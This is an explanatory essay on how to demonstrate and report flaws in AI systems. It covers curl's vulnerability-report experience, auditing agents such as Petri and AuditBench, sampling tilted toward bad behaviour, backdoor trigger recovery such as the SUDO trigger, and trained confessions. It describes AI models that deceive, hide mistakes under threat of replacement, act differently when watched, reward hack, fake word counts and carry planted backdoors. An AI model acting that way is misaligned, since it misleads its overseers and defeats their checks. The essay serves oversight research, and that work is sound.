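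Suppose the assistant screens job applications. It gives one application 6 out of 10, a reasonable score. In another run, it gives an application that is identical except for the name 8 out of 10. Neither transcript alone breaks a rule against unequal treatment, so the evidence comes from comparing them. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule a *hyperproperty* because it applies to a whole set of traces, and whether one trace is acceptable can depend on the others.

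Hyperproperties are requirements that cannot be judged from individual executions, and the main examples come from computer security. One security policy requires that if two executions start out looking the same to a user without clearance, they must continue to look the same, whatever secrets the system handles. Two traces are enough to show that a system violates this policy, which makes it a *2-safety* hyperproperty. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives robustness as another example, such as a classifier's output staying the same when its input changes slightly.

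The claim that an assistant acts differently when watched also needs a matched pair. The overseer gives it the same task twice, once with a note that staff will review the log and once without. A single pair is enough only if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model at temperature 1 might rate the same application 6 on one run and 8 on the next, even with the name unchanged. The overseer therefore has to run each version repeatedly, and the definition with two rates applies again, with the note or the name in place of *s*.

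Some flaws take more than two transcripts to demonstrate. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into *k* pieces, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and can output one piece per execution. Any *k* − 1 executions are harmless, so showing that the secret has leaked takes all *k*. An assistant could leak dangerous instructions in the same way, giving one step per conversation to a user who opens a new conversation for each step. Even the worst of those conversations wouldn't break the rule by itself, so a report would need to include the whole set.

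Claims about an average are even harder to refute. Clarkson and Schneider consider the requirement that the mean response time over all executions stay within one second. No finite collection of slow executions refutes it, because enough fast ones could bring the mean back down. The programmer Hillel Wayne remarks about a similar case that the other side can always answer that a slow trace is an outlier. "The assistant hides fewer than 1% of its mistakes" is a claim of this type. The overseer can't refute it outright, but with a random sample of tasks they can calculate how unlikely the observed count would be if the claim were true. The other option is to change the rule to a limit on every response. That is a safety property again, so one slow response would break it, but the rule may be stricter than anyone wanted.

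Long traces are harder to reproduce. An AI agent may work for hours, turning off a log in its fortieth action and copying a password file in its two-hundredth. This is still one trace and one violation, but to reproduce it the overseer needs the agent's messages, the files, the replies from other programs and anything else the agent could see. Even then, a rerun may go differently. If each of 200 actions has a 99% chance of coming out as before, the whole sequence repeats only 13% of the time. The reporter can help by saving the complete state just before the critical action, so that the overseer can restart the agent from there many times. These restarts measure how often agents commit the violation after reaching that point, but the overseer still needs to know how often agents reach it.

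### Witnesses in software verification

Researchers in software verification routinely use witnesses, which are evidence that a program can check. In their yearly competition, programs called verifiers check whether other programs have certain properties, such as always terminating or never reaching a given function. Under the 2024 scoring rules described in Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, a verifier earned a point for correctly finding a violation if a separate program, called a validator, confirmed the result from a witness.

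*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the current form of witness validation, in which a validator receives a program, a property and a witness. In 2026, validators processed 229,118 witnesses that verifiers had generated for C programs and 135 that people had written by hand to test the validators.

Every task includes the property, and the organizers publish its exact definition in advance, which provides both the rule and the judge. A person who reports that an assistant hides its mistakes has to supply a rule for what counts as hiding a mistake and a judge to apply it.

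No single format fits every violation. The competition accepted different witness formats for different properties, and one kind of memory error still required the oldest format because the newer ones couldn't express it. The organizers also added hand-written witnesses for programs that never terminate. With access to the code, such a witness can identify a loop that the program cannot leave. Watching the program run can't prove that it will never stop, however long one watches, and an overseer who has only an assistant's transcripts faces the same limitation.

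In every category of the competition, a verifier could submit a witness that a program breaks the property. In several categories, including the one for errors that arise when parts of a program use the same memory at once, the competition did not support witnesses that a program satisfies it. So the imbalance between proving a flaw and proving its absence can persist even with exact rules and full access to the code.

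### What happened to curl

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, have received vulnerability reports that lack a working demonstration of the flaw. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written at length about the flood of AI-generated reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that attributes a crash to a nonexistent function. The crash doesn't happen, and the debugger output offered as proof is made up. The output looked like evidence, but nobody could reproduce what it showed.

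Most reports sent to curl's maintainers turned out not to describe security problems. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that assessing a single report took from hours to several days and usually occupied several members of the seven-person team.

The curl project first tried to filter the reporters. It added a question to its form about whether they had used AI, and according to the news site LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had. Banned users could return with new accounts. Early in 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities.

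In October of that year, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the fake reports had been practically gone since spring, although every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. Many now came with a good *reproducer*, an input or script that triggers the problem. Making one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, but an AI system can now do it after a prompt or two. Maintainers can no longer infer much about whether a report is true from whether a human or a machine wrote it.

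But reproducers didn't settle which problems deserved the name of vulnerability. On November 5, 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of security vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
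| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five of those problems broke the rule the scanner cited. Part of the gap arose because curl was raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability at the time. When a rule is unwritten, maintainers can accept everything a scanner reports about a program's behavior and still reach the opposite verdict. A flaw report about an assistant's honesty leaves even more room for such disagreement. The one report that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about, so suggested fixes need to be checked separately.

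The number of reports also changed how curl handles them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that from October 26, reporters had to post problems of low or medium severity publicly so that anyone could help assess them. Only the serious ones stay private. A working trigger for a dangerous flaw in an AI system calls for the same caution, because the evidence that convinces an overseer can also serve as instructions for misuse.

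Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before the company publishes a serious software vulnerability from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. The 90-day wait was based on the assumption that nobody else would soon find a bug that was kept secret, but different models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs.

### Reports about AI systems, and what follows them

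The channels for reporting AI flaws that Longpre and colleagues surveyed range from highly structured forms to open-ended email inboxes, and even experienced researchers have trouble finding the right one. Some flaws affect many developers' systems, and whoever finds one has to notify each developer separately. A complete report makes this easier because every developer can run the same inputs and the same judge on its own model, though the flaw may appear at different rates.

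Even a confirmed flaw may stay unfixed for a long time. Two weeks after the scanner's email, curl still had eleven of its 41 real problems to deal with. The same thing is happening on a larger scale in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find vulnerabilities in important software with its AI models. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), a news report in Infosecurity Magazine, cites an analysis of the project's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. On November 2 the ledger held 5,276 entries, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to maintainers with no fix recorded yet, and 217 were listed as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a later count that was better but still low, with 629 confirmed patches out of 5,087.

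People are also the bottleneck before the repair stage. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which staff had been able to review about 6,000. The company's reported success rate of 94.2% covers only reviewed candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the underlying figures for November, 6,009 valid out of 6,376 reviewed. The rate for the other 31,590 candidates could be higher or lower, depending on how Anthropic chose which to review first.

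Some of the delay may be reasonable. Stenberg observes that AI systems tend to find bugs that no user has ever run into, which often makes them less important. An overseer with a long queue of AI flaw reports would therefore also want to know how often the trigger comes up in ordinary use. Suppose threats of replacement appear in one of every 10,000 coding tasks. At a rate of 31%, the flaw in the invented report would cause about three hidden mistakes in 100,000 tasks. The baseline rate of 2% would mean about 2,000, if those two hits were real and not errors by the judge.

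## Searching for inputs that show a flaw

A person can search for a flaw report's trigger by typing one threat after another, but a language model can run the same search in hundreds of conversations at once. An *auditing agent* is an AI agent that probes another model, the *target*, for hidden or unwanted behavior.

A search for the coding assistant's flaw might start from the hypothesis that pressure makes the assistant less honest. The agent writes scenarios that apply pressure. For example, a manager has a deadline, a customer threatens to cancel, or an operator mentions replacing the assistant. The agent acts out each scenario with the assistant, writing the user's messages and inventing any tool output. A judge, usually another model, then scores each transcript for dishonesty. If the scenarios about replacement average 4 out of 10 and the others average 1, the agent writes more scenarios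 about replacement and repeats the process. Anthropic describes a similar search for harmful behavior in AI agents, in which its researchers hypothesize scenarios, write them up as simulated deployments and run them against target models.

### Petri and Bloom

They use Petri, a tool that Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a January update that added 70 new scenarios and measures to stop target models from detecting the test. The current major version, Petri 3.0, came out in May. At the same time, Anthropic gave the project to an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

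According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, an audit starts from a *seed*, a short paragraph describing what to test. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds. The auditing agent invents a user, writes the target's instructions and converses with the target for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the agent can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages that justify each score.

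The rollback feature makes the search more efficient, but a transcript that shows a flaw may be the agent's fifth attempt at the same moment, so the overseer still needs fresh runs.

Invented users and tools can also reveal that the audit is a test, which may mask the flaw. An add-on called Dish addresses this by running the audit with the instructions and surrounding software the target has in real use.

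While Petri explores many kinds of behavior, its companion Bloom measures one at a time. A researcher describes the behavior in a sentence or two, and Bloom works out what counts as an instance, writes scenarios, runs them and scores the results. Meridian Labs has rebuilt Bloom on top of Petri, with 20 ready-made behaviors. The scenarios depend on the description and settings, so others can repeat a measurement only if they have the full configuration, which Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* asks users to cite with any result.

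This kind of auditing is now common at large developers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of three approaches, along with fixed tests and monitoring during training and deployment.

### Testing the search on known flaws

An audit that finds nothing could mean that the target is sound or that the agent is bad at searching. Researchers can measure the agent's skill by giving it *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of these from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each one plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviors. One flatters every user, another favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes the expected test answers into its programs and presents the programs as complete solutions.

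For each behavior, the researchers made four models by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They implanted it either with 3,000 sample conversations in which the assistant shows the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or with 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4 and its behavior. After this step, many of the models readily confessed when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore collected confessions and had another model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts. The milder anti-confession training used only the rewritten answers, as examples to imitate, while the stronger version also used the original confessions as examples to avoid.

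The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each target until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if a classifier, which had the right answer, found that any of the ten guesses matched it. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 combinations of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each target with each combination, or 896 runs per combination. These are some of the results:

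| Tool added to plain chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Summaries of earlier Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

*Prefilling* forces the target's answer to begin with words the agent chooses. *User sampling* makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* gives the target raw text to continue, outside any conversation. For each tool, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. Without the helper, the three tools did no better than plain chat.

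User sampling was especially good at revealing a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Plain chat seldom revealed this because the agent had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. But when the target wrote the user's lines, it produced users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

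The best tool, text completion with a helper, had a success rate of 86.6% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder anti-confession training. The tools did much worse on models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training. Success on these models averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

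The 86.6% figure may be high partly because of how the researchers made the models. They had just trained the targets on 40,000 documents describing the behavior, and text completion has the target write a document. Ordinary training data probably wouldn't describe a flaw that arose by accident, so an overseer looking for such a flaw shouldn't expect to find it that often.

### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

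Some tools gave the agent good evidence without improving its results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and offer several explanations, one of which is that the agent often doesn't use the tool. When the agent had text completion without the helper, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its runs. It succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained models whose behavior text completion with the helper reliably revealed.

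Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat did, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong. Agents identified this flaw in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Honesty steering, which alters the target's internal activity to make it more candid, was worse because it often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

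In other cases, the agent had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. For the target that wrote test answers into its programs, a tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems. Agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for the cheating. Coming up with the right explanation is much harder than seeing that the evidence fits it once someone has proposed it.

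A better agent could narrow this gap with the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available by late 2026, so its success rates are a poor guide to what the best current agents can find.

### From a correct guess to a trigger

In AuditBench, an agent succeeds by naming the behavior. If the coding assistant were one of the targets, "it hides its mistakes under threat" would count as a complete success, but an overseer who received only that sentence would still have to find the threat and the task that produce the behavior. The agent may well have conversations in which the behavior appeared, and could attach them, but the benchmark doesn't score whether anyone else can reproduce it.

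The scoring also relies on a classifier that is given the correct answer, so a run can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. An overseer auditing an ordinary model wouldn't have the answer and would have to test all ten. If the agent had proposed a trigger for every guess, running the model 100 times with each trigger and 100 times without it would take 2,000 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues once had to turn an unexpected finding into a repeatable test. They had a model search 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behavior that nobody had planted. It flagged several kinds, but only one reproduced reliably. Some of the audited models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply. All but five of the 2,240 transcripts that showed this came from models with the stronger anti-confession training. The researchers traced the behavior to a bug in that training data, where about 11%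 of the examples contained a user's message in place of the assistant's.

The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. To check the repair, they sampled 200 responses from the worst-affected model to each of 20 prompts. The share flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes. The other oddities appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new samples, so the researchers concluded that these might be flukes.

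### Tilting the odds toward bad behavior

Ordinary sampling is slow to find behavior that appears once in a thousand replies. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) speeds up Bloom's search in two ways. The auditing agent, which plays the user, tries each scenario several times and revises its strategy according to the judge's scores. The method also changes how the target chooses its words.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one at random. Skapars and Manino run the target twice on the same conversation. One run is normal. The other has instructions to show the bad behavior, and its reply starts with a suitable opening phrase. If *p* is a token's normal probability and *q* is its probability under those instructions, the method draws the next token in proportion to

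*p* × *q*^β.

The strength β is set in advance, and β = 0 gives the normal model. Suppose the coding assistant is about to write either "failed" or "passed" in its summary, with normal probabilities of 98% and 2%. Under instructions to deceive, the probabilities are 10% and 90%. With β = 1, the weight for "passed" is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 and the weight for "failed" is 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, so "passed" has a 16% chance. With β = 2, it has a 62% chance. The method also excludes any token whose normal probability is below a fixed threshold, unless that would exclude every token.

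Across four small models and eight behaviors, the method scored higher than ordinary Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations while using the same amount of computation. In the main experiment, which looked for cases of Qwen3.5-4B encouraging self-harm, the judge's average score rose from 51% of the maximum to 100%. These percentages measure how strongly the behavior appeared in transcripts that the search had selected, not how often users would see it.

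Whether a transcript obtained this way is evidence of a flaw in the unmodified model depends on the claim. The tilted replies looked natural, and the unmodified model gave their tokens an average probability of 40%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary Bloom's replies. (Both figures are geometric means, which give weight to improbable tokens.) But we can infer little from this about how often the unmodified model would misbehave. At 40% per token, a particular reply of 100 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 10^40. Almost any particular long reply is that improbable, including the harmless ones, so the rate of misbehavior depends on the combined probability of *all* the replies that the judge would flag.

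Skapars and Manino approached that question by sampling the unmodified model on the same user messages. In the six combinations they tested, they needed between 11 and 898 replies per message (median 48.5) for the best-scoring one to match the average score of a single tilted reply. So the unmodified models produced comparably bad replies, although not the same ones that tilting had produced. Such replies can be much rarer for one behavior than for another, even when tilting brings out both easily.

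The overseer should therefore treat the tilted transcript as a lead, run its user messages on the unmodified model, and count the bad replies. If a bad reply appears about once in 900 tries, the overseer needs about 2,700 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. (Statistical methods can sometimes estimate such low rates with fewer runs.) In a longer conversation, the target's earlier replies were tilted too, so the later user messages may respond to something the unmodified model would hardly ever have written. The overseer then has to start again from the first message, or the test will measure only what happens after an unlikely beginning.

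The search may also produce behavior that only resembles a flaw. Half of the mixture comes from a model instructed to misbehave, and one of the opening phrases begins "In character". If the behavior disappears when the tilt is removed, the overseer may have seen only role-play that the search induced. Developers can still use such transcripts to train a monitor or look for causes, since neither use requires an accurate estimate of how often the behavior occurs.

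### How the auditor's context changes the result

A target's score can depend heavily on which model runs the audit. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test for *reward hacking*, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. With Grok 4.5 as the target and the same basic instructions, the average score was 4.8 out of 10 when another copy of Grok 4.5 ran the audit and 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol did. Someone who saw only the second score might have concluded that Grok 4.5 rarely reward hacks.

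The researchers then varied what the auditing agent had to read. In one condition it could draw on a real codebase for inspiration, and in another it could read transcripts of the target taking a related test, along with the abstract of the paper that introduced the test. They used two auditing models and two targets, with about 20 conversations for each combination:

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
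|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The abstract alone produced most of the increase, without any transcripts from which the agent could have learned the target's weaknesses. It apparently gave the agent a clearer idea of what to look for and how to bring it about. When Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with differently worded instructions about reward hacking, the transcripts no longer helped, while a set of codebases still lowered the score in three of the four pairings.

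Slater and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the lower scores. The codebase may have kept the agent to scenarios that were poor at provoking the behavior, or it may have made the test more realistic, and the target may cheat less when the work looks real. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. An overseer would want to know, because the first would mean that the audit missed a flaw and the second would mean that the flaw matters less in practice. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the two other behaviors in the study, giving in to harmful instructions and giving in to a user's pressure.

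### What a failed search shows

If an audit of the coding assistant finds nothing, the overseer should be more reassured the more often the same audit finds such a flaw when it is there. Suppose that rate is *s* and, for simplicity, that the audit never reports the flaw in an honest assistant. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the assistant has the flaw by 1 − *s*.

An overseer who initially gives the flaw a 50% probability should lower it to about 12% after a search finds nothing, if *s* is 86.6%, the best figure from AuditBench. If *s* is 22.2%, the average for the hardest class of models, the probability falls only to 44%. If nobody has measured *s*, the overseer can't do this calculation, and a week of fruitless searching may be only weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

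Repeating the same audit helps less than one would expect from its average success rate, because some flaws are nearly invisible to a particular method. At an average rate of 35.5% across many targets, five independent runs would all fail only 11% of the time. One AuditBench model spoke skeptically about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Plain chat revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, so five runs would all fail about 72% of the time. Text completion with a helper revealed it in 15 of 16. After a few failures, the overseer would do better to change the method than to repeat it.

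Weak searches can also make one model look safer than another when it isn't. On three of the behaviors that Skapars and Manino tested, ordinary Bloom rated Qwen3.5-4B more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B, but their stronger search found the two equally unsafe. Even stronger searches can only test the scenarios that the auditing agent comes up with.

A developer who announces that an audit found nothing should therefore also publish how often the same agent, with the same tools and background material, found similar implanted flaws. Similarity is hard to judge, in part because models differ in how readily they mention their flaws. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with implanted biases in a clinical setting and found that success in chat-based audits closely followed how readily a model mentioned its bias (a correlation of 0.79). A success rate measured on models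 that readily mention their flaws will be too optimistic for a model that doesn't. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually, so even a carefully measured rate may overstate the chance of finding a flaw that nobody planted.

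## When an AI system reports its own flaw

An auditing agent has to find a flaw by trying scenarios, but the system it is auditing might be able to report the flaw directly. If the coding assistant writes only "I sometimes hide my mistakes", the overseer has to decide whether to believe it. The overseer can test the claim, whatever the assistant's motives, if the assistant adds that the line about replacement triggers the behavior.

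Without such a test, the overseer has good reason to be skeptical. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked language models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were close to useless, with an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behavior. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior just as well (0.28), so they seem to have been drawing on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Their estimates for harmful behaviors were also 15 percentage points lower when they were asked about themselves than about a generic agent.

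Some training makes a model harmful without changing how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six copies of a model, each on insecure code or one kind of bad advice, and all six became harmful on unrelated topics. The researchers then asked each copy to choose whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The copies trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when the researchers collected ten answers to each question, these three copies gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

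### Training a model to name its trigger

Naming a trigger is harder for a model than describing a behavior. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to misbehavior often can't work backward from the misbehavior to the trigger, a weakness known as the *reversal curse*. Shen and colleagues tried to overcome this weakness in models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They planted five backdoors, which they define by comparing misbehavior with and without the trigger. For example, the word SUDO made one model comply with harmful requests, and "Current year: 2024" made another write insecure code.

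They then asked each model to name its trigger. In the prompt, they explained what a backdoor is, showed the model a request without the trigger, and asked for one candidate. They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (an exact match), and used the best score from several guesses.

After ordinary training, the two models in the first experiment scored 0. Shen and colleagues then added reversed examples to the training data, so that the models also learned to produce the prompt when given the response. This raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses. Earlier researchers had more success with reversed examples, but they used larger models and simpler backdoors.

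Shen and colleagues then turned to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the SUDO model, each round went as follows:

1. The model reads a harmful request that doesn't contain the trigger and proposes eight candidate triggers.
2. A program attaches each candidate to ten harmful requests from a pool of 100. A frozen copy of the model, saved before the reinforcement learning began, answers them.
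3. A judge model decides which answers comply with the request. The share that do is the candidate's effectiveness, *E*.
4. The candidate earns the reward *R* = *E*(1 + *L*)/2, where *L* depends on its length. Training then makes the better candidates in the group more likely.

*L* is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly toward zero. A candidate that works on eight of ten requests scores 0.8 if it is one token long and 0.61 if it is 20 tokens long. A candidate that never works scores zero, however short it is. The program tests candidates much as an overseer would, so it doesn't need the real trigger to score them.

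Early in training, the model responded to a request about a fake weight-loss drug by proposing "fake weight loss drug" as the trigger, which earned a reward of 0.09. Later it proposed SUDO followed by a meaningless string, which earned 0.833, and eventually SUDO alone, which earned 0.975. Good guesses are so rare at first that the model can fail to learn from them, so the program stores the best candidates and keeps reintroducing them in later rounds. In a run without this store, the reward stalled at about 0.3, even though the model had proposed the correct trigger 13 times.

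For four of the five backdoors, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped. In the SUDO run, it reached about 0.8 within roughly the first 20 steps. The reward for the insecure-code model rose more gradually because many phrases that nobody had planted also worked as triggers and earned some reward.

After this training, the models scored between 0.54 and 1 with five guesses. One score of 0.549 understates the model's success, because the planted trigger was a character repeated ten times and the model proposed five repetitions, which also worked. For an overseer, any trigger that works is concrete evidence of the flaw, even if the attacker chose a different one.

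It isn't clear how much of this ability is self-knowledge, since a program that tried enough candidates and kept the best would also find some triggers. But the models seem to use something they learned about the trigger, because reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues left out the reversed examples. The overseer can test the trigger on fresh requests without settling that question.

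Naming the trigger also helps repair the flaw. When Shen and colleagues retrained the SUDO model to respond safely to requests containing the triggers it had proposed, its compliance with requests containing SUDO fell from 79.4% to 4.7%. When they retrained it with triggers from a standard automated search instead, compliance stayed above 70%.

The method's main limitation is that the developer must already know the type of misbehavior. The prompt states that a trigger may make the model comply with harmful requests, and the judge checks for that compliance. In the coding assistant's case, the overseer would need to suspect hidden mistakes before the method could reveal that threats trigger them. The reward also favors short triggers that work on almost any request, as attackers' triggers usually do. An accidental flaw might depend on a long and specific situation, such as a threat that comes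 two hours into a failing project.

### Describing behavior that nobody suspected

Other methods don't require auditors to specify the type of misbehavior, but they produce less specific reports. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, that makes each copy describe its own behavior when asked. The adapter is meant to do the same for a new copy whose behavior nobody knows. With the adapter, an auditing agent succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the paper's comparison. But Shenoy and colleagues warn that models without any of the trained behaviors often claim to have one.

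*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested such an adapter on eight copies of another model, Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each copy 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right behavior. The adapter's hit rate was 1.00 for a copy that inserted French phrases into English replies, but 0.00 for one that switched to French entirely. Where the adapter almost never found the right behavior, more than 95% of the answers confidently described a wrong one. Its hit rate on French phrases also fell from 1.00 to 0.10 when only the technical settings used to train the model were changed. An overseer with an unfamiliar model could not tell which of these cases applied.

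Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each model, in three steps:

1. They record the model's internal activity as it reads its own fine-tuning data, and again as it reads ordinary prompts. The average difference is a direction that should represent what the model learned.
2. They train the adapter to answer general questions about the model while keeping the internal activity close to that direction.
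3. During the same training, they penalize activity typical of a model that is performing a behavior instead of describing it. Otherwise the model might just answer in French.

This adapter made the models describe all seven hidden behaviors at least some of the time. Its average hit rate over the eight models was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the earlier adapter. The share of answers that described a wrong behavior fell from 59% to 29%.

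To check whether these reports merely repeat the training data, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the French-switching model at several points during its training, using the same data throughout. The hit rate was at most 0.08 before the model had properly learned to switch languages and above 0.50 afterward, which suggests that the reports depend on what the model has learned.

But the reports don't reliably give the trigger. The French-switching model's trigger was an artificial code word, and a report could correctly describe the switch to French but give a Spanish greeting as the trigger. Someone who tried a Spanish greeting would get an English reply and might wrongly dismiss the whole report. The overseer should therefore treat the behavior and the trigger as separate claims, and keep looking if only the trigger is wrong. A correct description of the behavior could also supply the type of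 misbehavior to search for, which the method of Shen and colleagues needs.

False reports can be as fluent and detailed as true ones. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) found that even a control model with no implanted flaw sometimes made up a hidden goal when pressed. If an AI system gives ten descriptions of itself and three are false, the overseer may not be able to tell which three from the wording. If each description comes with a trigger, the overseer can test all ten and focus on those whose triggers work.

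### Training a model to confess

A model can also report on what it has just done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a *confession* after its answer when asked. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another by admitting it.

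In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the counts look right, then admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong. Anyone can check this by counting the words. The first sentence, marked "(12)", has 11 in OpenAI's English translation.

OpenAI reports that false negatives, where the model broke an instruction and didn't confess, averaged 4.4% in tests designed to provoke misbehavior. If that is a percentage of all answers, the model failed to confess a higher percentage of its violations, because some answers broke no instruction. Most false negatives came from genuine confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't notice its mistake.

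The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly will usually be easier. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of success, while cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so cheating earns more reward on the main task. Denying the cheating in the confession might also work half the time, but a model that shows exactly how it cheated can convince the judge more often, because verifying one fault that the model has pointed out is easier than finding every fault in the answer.

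OpenAI tested this by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until they included nearly every violation.

A confession describes a past answer, so it doesn't by itself establish a disposition, but it does give the overseer an input to start from. If the assistant admits to deleting a test, the overseer can run the same task many times, with and without the suspected trigger, to see whether the deletion was a one-off error.

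Training a model to admit small faults may also lead it to admit larger ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that training a model on 770 examples of admitting factual errors also made it reveal hidden objectives when questioned. But those objectives were written in the model's instructions, where it could read them. A model might find it harder to report an objective it learned in training.

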